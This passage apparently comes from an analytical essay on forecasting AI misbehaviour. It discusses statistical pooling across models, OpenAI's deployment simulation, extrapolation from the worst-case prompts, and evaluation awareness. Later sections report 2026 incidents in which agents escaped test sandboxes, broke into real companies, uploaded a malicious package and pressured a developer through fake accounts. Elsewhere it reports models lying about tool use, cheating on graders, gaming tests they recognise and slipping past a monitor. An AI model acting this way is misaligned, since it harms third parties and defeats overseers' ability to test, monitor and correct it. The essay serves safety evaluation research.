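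Measurements of the languages, mainly how much web text exists in each and how far its grammar is from English, accounted for 92% of the variance between languages but only 23% of the model-by-language variance. They explained almost completely why some languages are harder for models in general, but little of why one model does unusually badly in a particular language.

The team also tested forecasts by leaving out each language in turn and predicting its results from the other 14.

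| What they predicted | Typical error with no data in the language | Typical error after 10 templates in the language |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of all models in the language | 3.2 points | 2.4 points |
| Score of one model in the language | 6.0 points | 4.2 points |

Predicted and actual scores for single models had a correlation of 0.96, which makes the forecasts look better than they were. Large models beat small ones by a wide margin in every language, so even a forecast that got only the effect of size right would have had a high correlation. The errors are more informative. In one of the largest, Apertus-70B, a Swiss open model, scored 23% in English when its size predicted 75%.

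Someone who had studied Apertus closely might have anticipated part of that miss. About 40% of Apertus's original training text was in English, compared with 90% for the Olmo models, which had by far the largest advantage in English. But less English text should only shrink that advantage, and Apertus models did about 21 points worse in English than in other languages. Part of this gap may reflect formatting rather than arithmetic ability, because the team counted an answer as wrong if the model didn't put it in the required format.

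Ten templates in the language were enough to cut the error for a single model by 30%. An evaluator could combine evidence of misbehaviour from other models with tests of a new model in the same way. For example, tests of other models can measure how much a user's repeated demands for a source for a false claim generally raise the rate of invented citations. Tests of the new model are then more useful for checking whether it departs from that pattern.

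Mathematical performance across languages may be unusually predictable, however, because everyone can agree on the right answer and the amount of text in a language is easy to count. Nobody has an equally simple measure of what makes a situation likely to produce deception, so the predictable share of misbehaviour could be well below 92%, even for the average model.

### Galton's problem

Enevoldsen and colleagues' statistical model also included a term for each model's family, so that a family with many versions would not count as many independent observations. The same problem arose in 1888, when the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in about 350 societies. Francis Galton, who chaired the meeting, asked how many of the cases were independent. If neighbouring peoples had copied a custom from each other or inherited it from common ancestors, Tylor might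 have counted one invention many times.

Comparative politics has the same problem. Many former British colonies have courts modelled on England's and give each parliamentary seat to the candidate with the most votes. A dataset that counts these countries as separate cases will show a strong link between the two institutions, but the British Empire spread both.

AI models can resemble one another because they have common origins. Models from one developer usually share data, methods and staff, and a new version often starts from an old one. Different developers also train on much of the same web text, and some train on output from competitors' models.

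Statisticians handle this by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise average. Suppose there are 30 models, 5 from each of 6 developers, and misbehaviour rates have a correlation of 0.6 between models from the same developer but are uncorrelated between models from different developers.

1. If all 30 were independent, the variance of their average would be V/30, where V is the variance of a single model's rate.
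2. Each model shares 0.6 of its variance with 4 others from the same developer. That multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4.
3. The result is 3.4V/30 = V/8.8, so the 30 models carry about as much information as 9 independent ones.

In general, n models in groups of m, with a correlation of ρ within each group, have an effective sample size of n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). Adding models from the same developers barely helps:

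| Developers | Models from each | Total models | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 30 | 8.8 |
| 6 | 10 | 60 | 9.4 |
| 6 | 100 | 600 | 9.9 |
| 12 | 5 | 60 | 17.6 |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 30 |

With six developers and a correlation of 0.6, the effective sample size can never exceed 6/0.6 = 10.

The correlation of 0.6 is an assumption, but a plausible one. The correlation between models from the same developer equals the share of the variation that lies between developers. Wang and colleagues estimate that share at roughly a third for blackmail and leaks, which would make the 30 models equivalent to about 13 independent ones, and at more than half for jailbreaks, which would make them equivalent to fewer than 10. Petrova and Burden's 24 models came from nine developers, and at 0.6 they would be equivalent to about 10.

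Estimates of the correlation between two behaviours also lose precision, though usually less, because the loss depends on the product of the two within-developer correlations. If both are 0.6, the 30 models provide about as much information as 12 independent ones. With 30 independent models, a correlation of 0.4 would be about 2.2 standard errors from zero, which most researchers would take seriously. With 12, it would be only 1.3 and could easily be due to chance. Many published regularities in model behaviour rest on samples of about 30 models.

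The same clustering helps forecasters when a new model comes from a familiar developer. If misbehaviour rates have a standard deviation of 2 points across the industry and a correlation of 0.6 between models from the same developer, data on five earlier models from that developer reduce the typical forecast error to about 1.4 points. For a model from a seventh developer, the typical error is about 2.1 points. The 30 models are therefore much more useful for predicting the next Claude or GPT than for predicting the first model from a new company.

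Anthropologists responded to Galton partly by choosing their cases more carefully. In 1969 George Murdock and Douglas White published a standard sample of 186 societies, selected to be as independent of one another as possible. AI researchers can't do the same, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. But researchers can check a regularity by leaving out every model from one developer, fitting the equation to the rest and predicting the ones they left out. If they leave out only one model at a time, the developer's other models remain in the data and the regularity can look more general than it is.

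Even this check assumes that developers are independent, but Goel and colleagues found increasingly similar mistakes among models from different developers. If every developer trained with graders that reward confident reports of tool use, their models might all lie about tools at similar rates, and partial pooling would rely heavily on the industry average. If one developer then fixed its grader, partial pooling would pull the forecast for its model towards the old rate, and the other models' results would not reveal the error.

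## Tests of both approaches on the same AI system

Only running the new model can show that its developer has fixed the grader. To find out whether running it improves forecasts, someone would have to predict the same behaviours of the same model in both ways and check the results after release. The deployment simulation by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI comes closest to such a comparison. Its forecast was within 5% of the true rate for lying about tools but 21 times too low for calculator hacking, so judging the method fairly requires the rest of its forecasts.

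### What the simulation covered

The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. They simulated each new model's release using conversations with its predecessor and tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or harmful effects on users, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern honesty and effort, such as claiming to have finished an unfinished task.

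The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out business accounts, coding work and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply to only some uses of the models. The simulation also stops after one reply, so it can't show how the user would have responded. In preliminary trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

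The team ran the simulations of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, so those results are weaker evidence than the forecasts for GPT-5.4.

### Predicting the direction of change

A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know which kinds of misbehaviour will become more common. OpenAI usually tests this by running old and new models on "challenging prompts", taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI has these tests for nine of the 20 categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the rate of misbehaviour in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of those 13, and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

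That gap is less impressive in detail, because it comes from only five cases. Both methods were right in seven of the others and wrong in one. Three of the five concern extremism, where no model failed any of the challenging prompts. A test that every model passes can't predict which will do worse. This is a real weakness of such tests, but it affects only one category. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the simulation was right about all four and the prompts about two.

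When rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the prompts in 9, which is close to chance. But mistakes about small changes seldom matter to a release decision.

### The contest with "no change"

Before looking at the outcomes for GPT-5.4, the team registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the no-change baseline. They tested it as follows:

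1. For each of the 20 categories, calculate how much better or worse the simulation scored than the baseline.
2. Average the 20 differences.
3. Reverse the signs of the differences in every possible combination, about a million in all, and recalculate the average each time.
4. Count how often the result favours the simulation at least as strongly as the real average did. If the simulation were truly better, this would seldom happen.

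Chance alone would produce a result at least this strong 66% of the time (p = 0.66), so the test did not support the hypothesis. An earlier version of the analysis had a more promising figure of 20%, but it contained a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 268, which made the baseline look worse than it was.

Other ways of summarising the results can hide this failure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, and Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. However, some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets this roughly right will have a high correlation. Applying the same measures to both methods, using the published rates for GPT-5.4,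 shows how little separates them:

| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | Simulation | No change |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with actual rates (logarithmic scale) | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Median error | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 1.5 |
| Largest error | Factor of 21 | Factor of 5 |
| Categories in which it scored better | 11 | 9 |

Of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation gave the less accurate forecast in only three: calculator hacking, emotional dependence and reinforcing delusions. In each of these, it predicted that the rate would fall from GPT-5.2's level, but the rate rose. Of the nine categories that changed less, it gave the more accurate forecast in only three.

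A forecaster can't choose between assuming continuity and studying the system closely based on how much its behavior will change, because before release they know only which changes the simulation predicts. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecast differed from GPT-5.2's rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and it beat the baseline in only four of them. A large predicted change was therefore not enough reason to prefer the simulation.

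The simulation's prediction that lying about tools would triple was still a reason to investigate, and the no-change baseline can never predict a rise. A developer could have read the flagged replies before release and decided whether to retrain the model. If the prediction had been wrong, the developer would have lost some staff time.

### Why it missed calculator hacking

Calculator hacking, or passing off arithmetic as a web search, first appeared in GPT-5.1, where it was the most common misaligned behaviour. When the team later simulated GPT-5.1's release, their automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour found it, so the method could have caught the problem before any user encountered it. But for GPT-5.4, the method predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear.

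A simulation of this kind can go wrong because people use the new model differently from the old one, or because the simulated setting differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by also running GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations after release:

- Any difference between that simulation and GPT-5.4's real rate must come from the setting, since the model and the conversations are the same.
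- Any difference between simulations of GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and on GPT-5.2's must come from the conversations.

The setting caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. The team had generated replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since corrected. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the setting, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for close study because better engineering can fix the setting, whereas nobody can collect conversations with a model before people have used it.

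OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports no calculator hacking in the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that release. With the old software, this result would have been weak evidence that the behaviour is absent in real use, because its simulation produced only about one in twenty of the cases that occurred there. The strength of the evidence now depends on whether the new software reproduces the behaviour in a model known to have it.

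### Checking the simulation before release

Developers can run that kind of check without waiting for the new model's results, by simulating the old model on its own conversations and comparing the simulated rates with those already measured. For GPT-5.2, the simulated harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 56.0. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 36.5. The simulated rates for the two models were nearly the same, so the simulation predicted almost no change, whereas comparing 36.5 with 56.0 would have suggested a large improvement.

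A simple correction applies the relative change between the two simulations to the old model's real rate. For harassment, this gives 56.0 × 36.5/37.6 = 54.4, which is much closer to the actual rate of 63.4 than the uncorrected forecast of 36.5. OpenAI adopted the same principle for GPT-5.6 by comparing its simulation with a simulation of GPT-5.5 instead of with GPT-5.5's real rates.

The published figures also allow a comparison between the simulation and forecasts based on several models. The simulation and the no-change baseline both use formulas and data from one model and its immediate predecessor, so their near-tie provides no evidence about regularities across many models. The table adds two forecasts that use GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 together, and covers the nine kinds of disallowed content for which all the figures exist. Error is how much worse a forecast scored than one that gave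 the true rates, with the no-change baseline set to 1.

| Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's real rate, adjusted by the simulated change | 0.5 |
| Simulation alone | 0.9 |
| No change from GPT-5.2 | 1.0 |
| Average of the three earlier models' real rates | 1.4 |
| Equation fitted to the three earlier models, using GPT-5.4's results on challenging prompts | 3.6 |

The average of three models did worse than the latest model alone, partly because some rates had been falling steadily. The rate of help with non-violent crime fell from 31.0 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 13.2 with GPT-5.2, so the three-model average of 22.6 was well above GPT-5.4's actual rate of 11.4. The equation's forecast of 0.7 was far too low because it came from a line fitted to only three points, and GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the challenging prompts about non-violent crime.

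These comparisons favour close study only weakly. They cover one release, and three models from one developer don't fairly represent the data a cross-model approach could use. The adjusted forecast's whole advantage over the plain simulation also comes from its prediction for harassment, and it is easier to think of a good correction after seeing the results.

Combining the forecasts also looks promising. Across all 20 categories, the simulation's error was 1.4 times that of the no-change baseline, while a plain average of the two forecasts would have had 0.7 times the baseline's error. The two forecasts had their largest errors in different categories, with the simulation far too low on fabricated facts and the baseline far too low on lying about tools. The average still has a lower error than either forecast when those two categories and calculator hacking are excluded.

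An evaluator can improve on equal weights by using the check on the old model. Before release, this check estimates the gap between test and use in each category, which partial pooling needs to set the weights. In the GPT-5.6 exercise, the typical gap was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT, so the simulation deserved more weight for disallowed content. The estimate can still be wrong if the new model uses its tools in ways the old one didn't.

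The no-change baseline would probably also be more accurate if it used the old model's misbehaviour rate from its most recent weeks instead of its average since release. In the typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next, though system prompt updates may explain some of this. Using recent conversations might improve the simulation for the same reason.

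### Coding agents

Simulating a coding agent is harder because it may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and contact other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this with real tools could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has a second model simulate the tools' responses. In an early version, another model was asked which of two transcripts was real, and it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator was given the original transcript, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to outside services.

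The simulation showed more severe misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5. OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored its own staff's use of the model. This agreement is good evidence that the simulation resembles real work, but weaker evidence that it can predict behaviour in advance, because some of the conversations came from staff who were already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

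The next forecast was in the opposite direction. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks and counted 73 severe cases for Sol and 34 for Astra. If the cases are independent, the difference is nearly four standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance. If the improvement also appears in real use, a no-change forecast would have missed it.

### Forecasts from public conversations

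Outside evaluators can't use private ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors agreed to publish their conversations in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The new models wrote replies to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave more in a given category.

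Because only the conversations changed, while the models and grading stayed the same, this comparison shows that knowing how people currently use a system improves forecasts of how it will behave. The benefit is greatest where use has changed most. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found errors about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to work with tools as in the rest. Most of the WildChat conversations they sampled have only one or two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

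Old conversations can reveal faults that the models in them did not have. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to its rate in real use, although the models that originally answered those users did not do this. Hiding the models' private reasoning from the grader, which outside evaluators usually can't see either, raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. It made a much larger difference to forecasts of concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without knowing how confident the model was.

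Public conversations also allow comparisons that no developer can make with its private data. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers reply to 10,000 WildChat conversations, and a GPT-5.4 judge checked the replies for any misalignment. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios to provoke misconduct. The two methods ranked the same model higher in 53 of 55 pairs, which is surprising for such different tests. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because ordinary conversations reveal a model's tendency towards serious misconduct or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults such as overconfidence.

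### One model's answers or other models' answers

A small experiment by Ho comes closer to isolating the choice between one system and many. The aim was to predict whether a model would say yes or no to statements about its personality and views, such as whether it is important to be kind. Ho compared two sources of data:

- The same model's answers to the most similar statements, averaged with more weight on closer matches.
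- Other models' answers to the same statement.

Both methods are formulas, so the main difference is whose answers they use. A model's own answers usually predicted better than other models' answers, and this held for every model except one even when Ho excluded all the closest matches. The strongest correlation between any two models was 0.76, for two sizes of Flan-T5. GPT-3.5's answers correlated only weakly with any other model's. A formula that combined all the other models' answers might have predicted better than these pairwise figures suggest.

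When Ho put the words "Hitler mode" in front of each question, a model's normal answers became poor predictors of its new ones. Most models' answers became more alike, probably because the prompt pushed them all to similar extremes, and other models given the same prompt became more useful for prediction. Answers that the same model had given to other questions in "Hitler mode" predicted its new answers much better than its normal ones did.

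When Ho added the prefix, the average similarity between a question and its closest match fell from about 0.9 to about 0.7, which could have warned a forecaster to be less confident. But the models are old, and a model that says it would take risks may not actually take them.

Ho's method needs a large store of the new model's answers. In 2024 Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed a method that needs fewer because it also uses other models' results. An evaluator asks the new model a small set of reference questions, then uses the earlier models' results to predict its answers to other questions. Suppose 40 earlier models gave the same pattern of reference answers as the new one, and 30 of them invented a source when a user demanded one. The evaluator would put the new model's chance of doing so at about 75%. The method combines both approaches in one formula, much as Enevoldsen and colleagues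 did for maths problems. It works only if the link between reference answers and other behaviour is the same in the new model as in the earlier ones.

Evaluators could also ask the model to predict its own behaviour. Felix Binder and colleagues introduced a design in 2024 in which one model learns to predict its own answers and a second learns to predict the first model's answers from the same examples. If the first model predicts better, it may have information about itself that its recorded answers don't contain. A simpler explanation is that the model may work out its answer silently and then describe it, which requires no wider knowledge of its own tendencies. Self-prediction is also least trustworthy for the behaviour evaluators worry about most, because a model that lies about its searches might also lie when asked whether it would do so.

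## Rare, new and concealed behaviour

If a model's account of itself is least trustworthy on serious misconduct, an evaluator may prefer to run the model and count its failures, but this is likely to miss very rare ones. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10 million conversations. A test of 1 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of catching it. If users then have a billion conversations with the model, it will happen about 100 times.

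A test without failures sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians therefore treat 3/n as the highest rate reasonably consistent with no failures in n trials, and call this the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Highest plausible rate | Failures at that rate in a billion conversations |
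|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

OpenAI's deployment simulation has a similar limit. Before checking real traffic, Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate of about 3 in 100,000 or higher, the lowest rate they expected to detect. They could have missed rarer behaviour that still affected many users.

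Adding the records of earlier models greatly lowers the limit on the failure rate only if every model fails at the same rate. In that case, ten earlier models with a million clean conversations each would lower the limit to 3 in 10 million. But some models may have a serious fault that others lack, and then the number of trials is the number of models. Ten clean models are compatible with up to 26% of all models having the fault, because at that share ten models would all be clean about 5% of the time (0.74^10). The limit is looser still if the ten come from only a few developers.

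### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

An evaluator can learn more from a clean test by measuring how close each prompt came to causing a failure. A model that refuses to explain how to make chlorine gas may still comply once in a million attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, p, and use it to forecast failures in much larger samples:

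1. Collect some prompts of one kind, such as 1,000 attempts to obtain instructions for making a poison, and measure p for each.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line. The worst of 100,000 prompts should have roughly the score that only 1 prompt in 100,000 reaches.

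Suppose 1 prompt in 100 has a p of at least 10^−6, and 1 in 1,000 has a p of at least 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third over this tenfold increase in rarity. On the fitted line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, to −2.67 for 1 prompt in 10,000 and −1.78 for 1 in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would therefore succeed about once in 60 attempts, compared with about once in 10,000 for the worst prompt in the original test.

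Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mainly with Claude models from 2024. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a test of 900 prompts that finds no failures can't on its own rule out a failure rate of up to 1 in 300.

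Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts for the single worst prompt were within a factor of ten, but some of the others were far off, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A rival method that fitted a curve to all the prompts had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, against 34% for the new method. Before a release, underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it.

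The advantage was smaller for misaligned choices. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under many system prompts. For questions where no system prompt in the test had made the model favour the misaligned answer, their forecasts of the highest probability of that answer were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the rival method. A model may also act differently from how it answers such questions.

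This is close study of one model, but it relies on a regularity across prompts rather than across models. A line through ten points is sensitive to which prompts happened to be in the test, so an evaluator might make it more stable by partially pooling it with the lines for earlier models. The method assumes that later prompts are of the same kind as those in the test. Jones and colleagues changed only the number of prompts, by a factor of up to 1,000, whereas real attackers adapt and users find new uses for a model. The evaluator also has to know which behaviour to measure.

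### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves differently when tested, adding more prompts to the test won't correct the problem. According to Digital Today, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recognised traditional evaluations as tests 99.72% of the time. It also judged 5.12% of simulated conversations and 5.38% of real ones to be tests. The simulation largely avoids the problem because its conversations began with real users.

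The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to make invented tests more realistic. Its *Investigating models for misalignment* describes a simulated workplace in which a model acts as a coding agent inside an AI company. To find out how models recognised tests, AISI took real tasks from its own staff's use of Claude and ran them in the simulation. Models couldn't reliably tell these runs from the originals, so the setting was no longer the main clue. But when asked, they could still pick out tasks designed to test alignment.

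None of the three Claude models in that study sabotaged safety research, although two often refused to do the research. AISI cautions that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

Recognising a test changed how models behaved in an experiment on training them not to scheme, described by The Decoder. The models took more covert actions when researchers removed remarks about being tested from their written reasoning, and fewer when researchers added such remarks. Evaluators usually worry about this bias because it makes a model look safer than it is.

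Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared tests with similar real use for six models at OpenAI, on long tasks in which an agent encounters a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it the test's purpose changed its score substantially, and true and false descriptions had opposite effects. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged a test's purpose. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning it would otherwise respect.

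Small changes in wording can therefore change results a great deal. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task that tempts models to cheat: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The result is tentative and concerns one sentence in one task, but it fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding, because the sentence reveals what the benchmark measures. If only one of two evaluators included the sentence, their published cheating rates for Fable 5.2 could differ by a factor of about five.

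peralice also found that Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the environments built to tempt it. On an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, it did cheat. It seemed to lie about its work and exploit weak graders about as often as Claude Opus 5.5, which had cheated three times as often in the environments built as temptations.

Evaluation awareness distorts forecasts based on other models as well as close study of one model, because past scores come from the same kinds of tests. Suppose three successive models each misbehave in 4% of real tasks but behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test. If they recognise 10%, 50% and 90% of tests, their measured rates of misbehaviour will be 3.6%, 2.0% and 0.4%. A forecaster who extends this trend will expect the next model to behave almost perfectly, although the rate in real tasks has stayed at 4%.

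Models have been recognising tests more often. Anthropic looked for signs in its models' internal activity that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers can't correct for it. Other developers' models don't provide an unbiased comparison either. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly American levels within months.

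An evaluator could count only the tests that a model fails to recognise. In the example, that would give the right answer, 4%, for all three models. In practice, the unrecognised tests are probably the most ordinary ones, and the worst misconduct may occur only in situations strange enough to look like tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, adversarial audits, and monitoring during training and deployment. Monitoring real work avoids an artificial setting, but it can reveal a failure only once the model is in use.

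### The break-ins of 2026

New behaviour is even harder to foresee, because evaluators may not have thought to test for it. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agent took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. It got in through a malicious dataset that exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's data processing, then gained wider privileges and moved through internal systems. OpenAI traced the attack to models it had been evaluating with reduced safeguards, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

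On July 30 Anthropic reported three break-ins by Claude models, found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It later found a fourth, from January. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. In the case that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

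AISI had a separate incident with the same model, this time after deliberately giving it internet access. The model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Evaluators had already seen milder versions of this behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had searched for users' credentials without permission. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, AISI found in July that all five leading models it tested tried to cheat in its hacking exercises, at rates of 8% to 14%. A generalist could reasonably have forecast that the next model would cheat about one time in ten, but that forecast would not have covered whether the cheating would reach real companies.

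Close study before release did no better. Anthropic admits that its audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. As with the Arab uprisings, past observations covered too few of the relevant conditions.

An overall failure rate can be misleading. The first three incidents involved six runs, about 1 in 23,500 of those reviewed. When Anthropic simulated similar conditions, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. That rate is probably inflated, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misconduct. Even so, a failure can be rare overall because the situation that triggers it is rare, and testing more runs without that situation won't reveal it.

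### What close study found afterwards

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the internet was a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran the models from particular moments in the transcripts, changed the evidence the models saw, asked them follow-up questions and examined their internal activity. The researchers concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that would have required them to stop, and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

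Stronger signs that the systems were real made little difference to Mythos 5's behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the company it had reached as real but treated it as covered by the exercise. In reruns, it interacted with the company's systems about 69% of the time. The rate was about 67% with a record showing that the company had existed for years, 23% with a notice forbidding access, and zero with a firmer instruction from the operator. A forecaster who treated the two models as examples of one behaviour would have expected the same information to change both models' behaviour.

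Researchers also reran a third model, which Anthropic used internally and which had stopped its attack after realising that its target was real. When restarted from that point, it backed down only about 5.5% of the time, so its restraint in the original transcript was largely luck.

Because Anthropic had access to the model's training, it could run a test that no outsider could. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one without certain exercises that teach a model to accept failure when a task has no legitimate solution. The released version had done slightly worse in alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. After the incidents, the researchers took a copy saved midway through training and trained it with more of these exercises. The retrained copy averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower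 is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The company now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake, though it has not found a single root cause.

The new simulations also allow a rough comparison with forecasts from other models. The table uses the average of four earlier Claude models as the cross-model forecast.

| Model | Severely harmful act in a capture-the-flag task | Attempt to escape a test environment |
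|---|---|---|
| Average of four earlier models | 27% | 52% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The earlier average would have predicted Mythos 5's escape attempts fairly well but missed its extreme result in the capture-the-flag task. For the two later models, the same average would have predicted severe harm well, but assuming no change from Mythos 5 would have been badly wrong. Both forecasts would have been much too high for these models' escape attempts. Nobody could have made these comparisons in advance, because Anthropic built the tests after the incidents and modelled one partly on what Mythos 5 had done.

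It is also unclear how much the later models have improved. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the models' better conduct. In Anthropic's simulation, both later models did severe harm only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. Recognising the simulation seemed to make misconduct more likely in this case, so an evaluator can't assume that evaluation awareness always makes a model look better than it is.

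Concealed intentions also make it harder to rely on a model's written reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning described a simulation and the monitor concluded that no real harm was occurring. When researchers hid that reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about 50%. Mythos 5 did not try to hide its actions, and a model that did might be harder to catch.

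### Did one company's incident warn the others?

The earliest of these break-ins happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, so it couldn't serve as a warning in the months between. On July 21, OpenAI publicly identified its models as the source of the Hugging Face attack. Only nine days later, Anthropic reported incidents that were already in its records.

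The warning was more useful for later tests. Anthropic built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, and none of the eight production models it tested carried it out. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flawed grading carried it out in 38% of runs. Other developers can therefore investigate whether training has rewarded a new model for cheating. OpenAI included a test related to the incident in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, but cautioned that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

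The incidents are much less useful for estimating a base rate. All four in Anthropic's assessment came from exercises built by the same outside partner, so they are not four independent observations. The models were also running without the safeguards in released products. Anthropic found that its safeguards against hacking would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that its production guardrails would have detected the attack as unsafe. The incidents do show that such behaviour isn't limited to one company's models, which is reason enough for any developer to check its test environments and search its old transcripts.

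### From evidence to a risk judgement

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines evidence from several models with close study of the new ones. It argues that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely" in the models it covers, on four grounds:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models makes it unlikely.
- Experiments with deliberately adversarial training make it somewhat unlikely.
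- The training that these particular models received is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The company's alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

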